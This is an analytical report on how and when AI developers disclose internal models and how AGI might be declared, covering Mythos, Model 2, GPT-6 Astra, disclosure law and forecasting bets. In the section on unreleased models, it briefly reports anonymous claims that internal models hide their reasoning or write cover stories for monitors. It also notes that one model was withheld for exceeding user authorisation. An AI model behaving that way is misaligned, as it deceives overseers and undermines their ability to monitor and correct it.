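Three cases are not enough to show that disclosure is getting faster. GPT-4 was a product, and OpenAI spent months preparing it for customers. The Navier–Stokes proof was a discovery that OpenAI thought a rival might have made too, so waiting risked losing credit for it. The table is also biased toward short delays, because it can include only systems that the public has heard of. If a company trained a remarkable system in 2024 and has never mentioned it, that delay is already longer than any in the table.

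### The Mythos leak

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, and nearly 3,000 unpublished files were there. Two security researchers, one at LayerX Security and one at the University of Cambridge, found and reviewed the material. Anthropic closed access after Fortune contacted it, and blamed "human error".

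According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the draft had two versions that differed only in the model's name, Mythos or Capybara, and the Capybara version kept the Mythos subtitle by mistake. In both, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other at hacking and said it would be expensive to run.

The leaked document was a draft of a publicity post, so there's little reason to trust it more than the finished announcement, even though leaks are often more candid than published documents. Anthropic's confirmation was more useful. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was testing its most capable model yet, with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". This established that the model existed and that Anthropic thought highly of it. Anthropic didn't provide examples, test scores or patched flaws until it announced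 Project Glasswing on 7 April.

A forecasting question could therefore reasonably use either date, depending on which capability it asks about. The public learned on 26 March that Anthropic had a model clearly better than Opus 4.6. For the ability to find flaws in every major operating system, 7 April is the better date, since nobody had described that ability in public before then.

Several groups knew about Mythos before the public did. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February, and some customers were testing it by the time of the leak. Three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Because of a default setting, the public found out 12 days earlier than Anthropic had planned.

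Anthropic's regular safety reporting would not have revealed Mythos any sooner. Its February risk report discussed no model stronger than Opus 4.6, though staff had an early version of Mythos before the end of that month.

### Models that stay inside

Anthropic revealed another internal model in its next risk report, in August 2026, and called it only "Model 2". According to the report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff use the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. It is a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos was on Opus 4.6. The company has no current plans to release it.

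How much better Model 2 is depends on the measure. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, or about a month of progress at recent rates. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A model built for internal research might well show this pattern, improving a lot on the work the company cares about and little elsewhere. Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

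The report covers events up to 15 July, so Model 2 had probably existed for at least a few weeks when the public learned of it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when its training ended. The same report describes another model, "Model 1", which is broadly similar to Mythos, and the company told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release.

A company can also keep a model internal because it behaves badly, even if it isn't unusually powerful. In late September, OpenAI said it had not released GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

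A much broader claim appeared a week later, on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. The report cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates.

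Even without unnamed sources, the evidence makes it close to certain that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models that beat their products on at least some important tasks. Anthropic described Model 2 in a published document, and Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased OpenAI model produced hundreds of proofs that anyone can download. TechRadar's *OpenAI multiplie les découvertes scientifiques, et certains chercheurs parlent d'une « bombe géante »* reports that Sam Altman said yes without hesitating when asked on a podcast whether OpenAI had discoveries it hadn't published.

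Other parts rest entirely on the anonymous accounts:

- that the gap is large across the board, including in science and cybersecurity
- that the strongest internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a cover story for the people monitoring them
- that staff are debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models, or to stop training new ones

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but they aren't all independent, because colleagues hear the same rumours and see the same internal charts. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. None of the published claims quantifies how far ahead the internal models are.

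In their replies, the companies neither confirmed nor denied how large it is. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and that the GPT-6.2 models OpenAI began selling in November are separate from the systems under debate.

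Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures caught up, and had put off the early training of its next model from November to January. If such pauses become common, the public will wait longer to use new models after they are built, even if companies keep disclosing them promptly.

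### Why silence is hard to read

According to a well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, this sort of secrecy shouldn't last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Grossman's about sellers who know the quality of their goods and Milgrom's about a salesman who can choose what to tell a buyer.

Suppose many AI companies each have one internal model, and the models' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Investors value each company at the score they expect its model to have. A company can stay silent or publish its true score, which anyone can check at no cost.

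If every company stays silent, investors expect each model to score 50. A company whose model scores 90 is then undervalued, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. Investors now know that the silent companies are all below 50 and expect 25 from them, which gives every company between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. The expected score of the silent companies drops to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until nearly every company has published and only the one with the worst possible model has nothing to gain by doing so.

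A cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Robert Verrecchia worked this out in 1983 for managers whose announcements would help competitors. If publishing costs c, a company with score x is indifferent when what it gets from publishing equals what investors expect from silent companies:

x − c = x/2, so x = 2c

With a cost of 10 points, companies below 20 keep quiet and the rest publish. Silence still means that the model is weak.

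But for AI companies the cost probably rises with the quality of the model. Nobody copies a mediocre model, regulates it or uses it to attack a bank. Suppose publishing is free below a score of 80 and costs 60 points above it. A company with a score of 95 would then keep only 35 by publishing. Now two groups stay silent, the weak and the very strong. If m is the score investors expect from a silent company, companies below m have no reason to publish, and m has to equal the average of both groups:

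m = (m × m/2 + 20 × 90) / (m + 20)

This gives m ≈ 43. Companies between 43 and 80 publish. Those above 80 stay silent, because investors then value them at 43, while publishing would leave them with at most 40. About a third of the silent companies have the best models, and investors can't tell which ones they are.

The numbers are invented, but the drawbacks of disclosure are real. Rivals learn what is possible, which can be most of what they need, as when a rumour set off OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. Disclosure also leads governments to intervene, as the Commerce Department did in June when it restricted Anthropic's models. And a detailed description of a dangerous capability can help people who want to misuse it.

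The argument depends on two other assumptions that fail here. The first is that outsiders can easily check a claim, which is true of an internal model only when it produces something like a proof. The second is that outsiders know there is something to disclose. Buyers can infer that a used-car dealer who won't discuss the engine is hiding something because they know every car has one, but before August, nobody outside Anthropic knew to ask about Model 2.

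Companies still have some reason to disclose, because they want credit, recruits and investment, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The three days between OpenAI's proof and its announcement suggest that competition for credit can lead to disclosure very quickly. This pressure is strongest for results that sound impressive and reveal little to competitors. A better way of training models is worth more as a secret, so theorems are likely to become public much sooner than methods.

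### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle this wasn't necessary. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep secret another for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical way to do this, but Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973. Malcolm Williamson soon found a different method that let two people agree on a secret key in public.

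GCHQ made the work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. This was nearly 28 years after Ellis's paper and 24 years after Cocks's method.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with essentially Williamson's method. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method in 1977. So the public learned that public-key cryptography was possible within about four years of Cocks's discovery, but didn't learn who had discovered it first until some twenty years after that. A bet on when anyone would invent public-key cryptography, settled by public revelation, would have paid out on 1976. That date would have been years too late, and the public wouldn't have learned of the error for about two decades.

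GCHQ had almost no reason to disclose the discovery. It had no customers to impress, its staff were legally bound to silence, and an intelligence agency gains from other people not knowing what it knows. In 1987 Ellis wrote an account of the discovery, which GCHQ kept secret for ten years. He explained in it that cryptographers normally reveal such secrets only when there is clearly nothing more to gain by keeping them.

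An AI company could hardly hide a major model for so long. Hundreds of employees use it, some leave for competitors, and more than two dozen people were willing to talk to Axios. Rivals using similar methods are also likely to reach the same ability soon. A single result or technique known to five people is more like Cocks's method, and might stay secret until somebody else finds it.

### What developers have to report

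Three sets of rules cover the largest AI developers, and all three are mainly about danger. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it doesn't apply until 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

| Rules | Start | Duties for a model used only internally | Who is told | What the public gets |
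|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The company's general safety framework, and from 2027 a yearly anonymised report on incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | Largely modelled on California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The company's safety framework and the office's annual report |
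| Code of practice, EU | August 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | Disputed, since most duties start when a company puts a model on the market | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary, where one is needed to assess or reduce risks |

Under SB 53, a company must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others. Giving Mythos to about 50 partners would probably count, but using Model 2 inside the company would not. The state receives only a summary of Model 2's risk assessment, and that summary is exempt from California's public-records law. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An internal model that could prove any theorem in a textbook, but couldn't help build a weapon, attack a network or escape its developer's control, might never appear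 in these documents.

European law is less settled. A passage in the preamble to the AI Act exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exemption covers Model 2. A regulator could reply that a model that writes code and training data for products sold in Europe is essential to those products. Even if the regulator won, the full report would go to the AI Office, not the public.

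There was little beyond this at the federal level. In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) wrote that the US government required "zero transparency" from AI companies. Several of them have since signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police their own models.

A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, illustrates how much disclosure depends on someone asking. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents. Casar demanded details in August, and in the follow-up he complained that the company still hadn't fully answered whether it had told any government body, the affected parties or the public about certain events.

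In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would close part of this gap. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before using it internally or selling it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models. The law would reveal a good deal about accidents inside the labs, but as described it wouldn't require a company to announce a model that had become very good at something harmless.

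## Who can declare that general intelligence has been reached?

None of these rules would require a company to announce that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can. A company that wanted to announce it would have no accepted way to show it, because researchers have never agreed on a test. People have tried to get around this by writing AGI into a contract, simply announcing that it has been reached, drawing up checklists, and naming a person to decide.

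### A clause worth billions

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from that point. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

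That definition leaves a lot for the judge to decide. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and a system might outperform the average worker but not a good one. The judge in this case also stood to gain by deciding that the definition had been met.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was less precise than it looked, because the systems only had to be able to earn the money, so someone would have had to judge a profit forecast. Profit is also an odd measure of intelligence, since a very successful advertising program might qualify. Competition could keep the price of a system as capable as any person too low for it to meet the threshold.

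In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent expert panel to their agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but the panel would then have to verify the declaration. The panel could not raise the question itself. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to run through 2030. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they didn't publish it.

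Microsoft would have kept its rights until the panel finished, however early OpenAI had made its declaration. A delay would therefore have been very profitable for Microsoft, whereas a slow committee can't change the answer to the Metaculus question on general AI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue. If revenue were $50 billion a year, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft more than $800 million for each month of deliberation. With that much at stake, both companies could have afforded to argue for years about the word "most", and the loser would have had good reason to challenge the panel's verdict in court.

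OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI milestone in their agreement, which nobody could define, with dates and a payment cap before anyone had to decide whether it had been reached. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* sets out the amendment of 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

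### Two announcements in September

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the launch as the arrival of AGI. He said "I think it might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) also quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the AGI threshold might fall at the previous model, Astra or the next one.

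Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel and put Microsoft's rights in doubt. By September OpenAI could talk about AGI without contractual consequences, which makes such talk weaker evidence that AGI has been reached.

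OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't use the term. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the posts left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. The omission may have an ordinary explanation, but GDPval is the score most directly relevant to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

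Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had made a similar claim on a podcast in March, where the test was whether an AI could create a $1 billion company, but that he didn't mention this test in September. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

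Marcus was right about Huang's post. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang may still be right, but he would have had good reason to write the same thing about a model that was excellent but not generally intelligent, so his post is weak evidence. Marcus also has a reputation to protect, as a sceptic, though he acknowledged reports that Astra was "a genuine advance" in a passage that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

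Brockman's remarks wouldn't settle the Metaculus question either. He speaks for the developer, but he didn't mention any of the question's four tests and was unsure which model he meant. If he had said "GPT-6 Astra can meet all four criteria," that might have resolved the question that afternoon. "We're in the AGI era" can be true by the speaker's own definition without establishing whether a model can pass any of the four tests. Huang named a model and didn't hedge, but he isn't its developer.

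Investors seemed unimpressed. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after the post, although some companies that depend heavily on OpenAI gained. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many other things, and that real interest rates are a better signal. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates, but Astra barely moved them. Real rates are a useful check on claims that the economy is about to change radically. They can't establish whether a system is generally intelligent, since such a system might be too expensive or unreliable to affect growth for years.

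### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The tests are based on different ideas of general intelligence. Turing's imitation game, the original Turing test, involves only conversation. The coffee test, attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a chatbot that passed Turing's test could have no means of attempting. Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay.

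Astra's scores were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also got nearly full marks on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's memory features, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. In an article by ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, the AI researcher Toby Walsh explains that these games measure only one part of intelligence. He suspects that the word "general" means there will never be a single test.

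AGI Society's only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes one experiment in which people talked for five minutes to a person and to GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. Astra would very likely do at least as well, but that is an inference from a different system's results.

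This kind of inference is riskier when the systems differ more. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra only formalised and checked it, so the discovery isn't evidence of what Astra can do alone. Similarly, an impressive list of AI systems from 2026 could include ones that prove theorems, predict protein structures, drive cars and wash dishes, without showing that any one system can do all four.

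One system's failure doesn't show that another would fail, either. Halperin judged that AI was nowhere near AGI partly because he had to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his old playlists to Spotify. That episode provides little evidence about Astra.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus had already agreed on a checklist with someone who expected AI to pass it. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, posted on 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They sorted the tasks by the people who could do them:

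- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

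A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. A task counts as achieved if it could have been done with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. This avoids the problem with the 2016 survey, in which a task like Angry Birds counted as unachieved because no lab had tried it. However, the judges may have to estimate what would have happened if someone had tried.

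The judges have not published a ruling on any task. The evidence is strongest for converting proofs. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it can do this, but the clarified rules require success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The evidence on games is also strong. AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, though the judges would have to decide whether small turn-based games can represent "almost any" video game.

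The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs give AI a plausible claim to the Nobel-calibre discovery too. The judges would need to decide whether mathematics counts as science here, whether the results shift a paradigm, and whether the work at OpenAI was done with "little or no human involvement". Bubeck and Buckmaster disagree about the last question.

That decision could settle the bet. Brundage can lose two tasks and still win, so if the judges accept a discovery, AI could fail at both the books and the screenplays as long as it managed everything else. Several of the remaining tasks look easy for a 2026 model to do once, but "bug-free" and "without hallucinating any cases" are claims about reliability, which a few good samples can't establish.

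Brundage gave 10 to 1 odds, so his side of the bet makes sense only for someone at least 91% confident of winning. In an early snapshot of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. The results of 2026 came later and should have raised his chances considerably.

### Do the goalposts keep moving?

Some people think that critics will reject any test once a machine has passed it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of this. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

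The complaint is half right. Hardly any well-educated adults could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, so a system could match them at everything and still fail that task. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Passing just six doesn't show that a system lacks it, so the list can't be used to rule AGI out. But Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra. He and Brundage fixed them 20 months before it came out, and before he helped write the definition.

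There can also be good reasons to drop a test. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play master-level chess. Deep Blue did it mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. People who then dropped chess as a test of general intelligence were learning from evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue similarly that benchmarks are a poor guide to real-world flexibility. The argument would be more persuasive if critics who reject a test always said, before the next model appeared, what would convince them instead.

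ARC Prize deliberately releases harder puzzles as models improve. This is sensible for measuring progress, but it means a high score on the latest series can't be a fixed criterion for general intelligence.

The standard for general intelligence can also be lowered. Forrester published its own criteria in August 2025 and deserves credit for doing so before it assessed Astra. By those criteria, it found that Astra is "competent AGI", the lowest of four stages. A system at this stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a strange thing to call general. Forrester also did the scoring itself, and judged that Astra had only just passed on two of the three abilities it looked for.

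### Asking Nick Bostrom

The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament found a way to avoid writing a test at all. They asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, give the median probabilities:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
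| Superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI (only five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Bostrom doesn't sell chips, and anyone can check whether he has said that general intelligence has been reached. Unlike a fixed checklist, he can also take account of evidence that nobody foresaw in 2022. But forecasters then have to predict his judgment as well as the technology. He might use the term unusually, change his mind or decline to answer, and one team listed the difficulty of convincing him among its reasons for doubt. The longest forecasts presumably needed someone to stand in for him, since he would be 127 in 2100.

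The forecasters also seem to have expected Bostrom to affirm AGI long before AI could do everyone's job. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of this by 2070, yet they had put the chance of Bostrom's affirming AGI by 2050 at about 21%. Experts gave 25% for the survey question and 45.5% for the Bostrom question. Bostrom's lower bar is the simplest explanation for the gap, but the comparison is rough because more people answered the survey than the Bostrom question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy.
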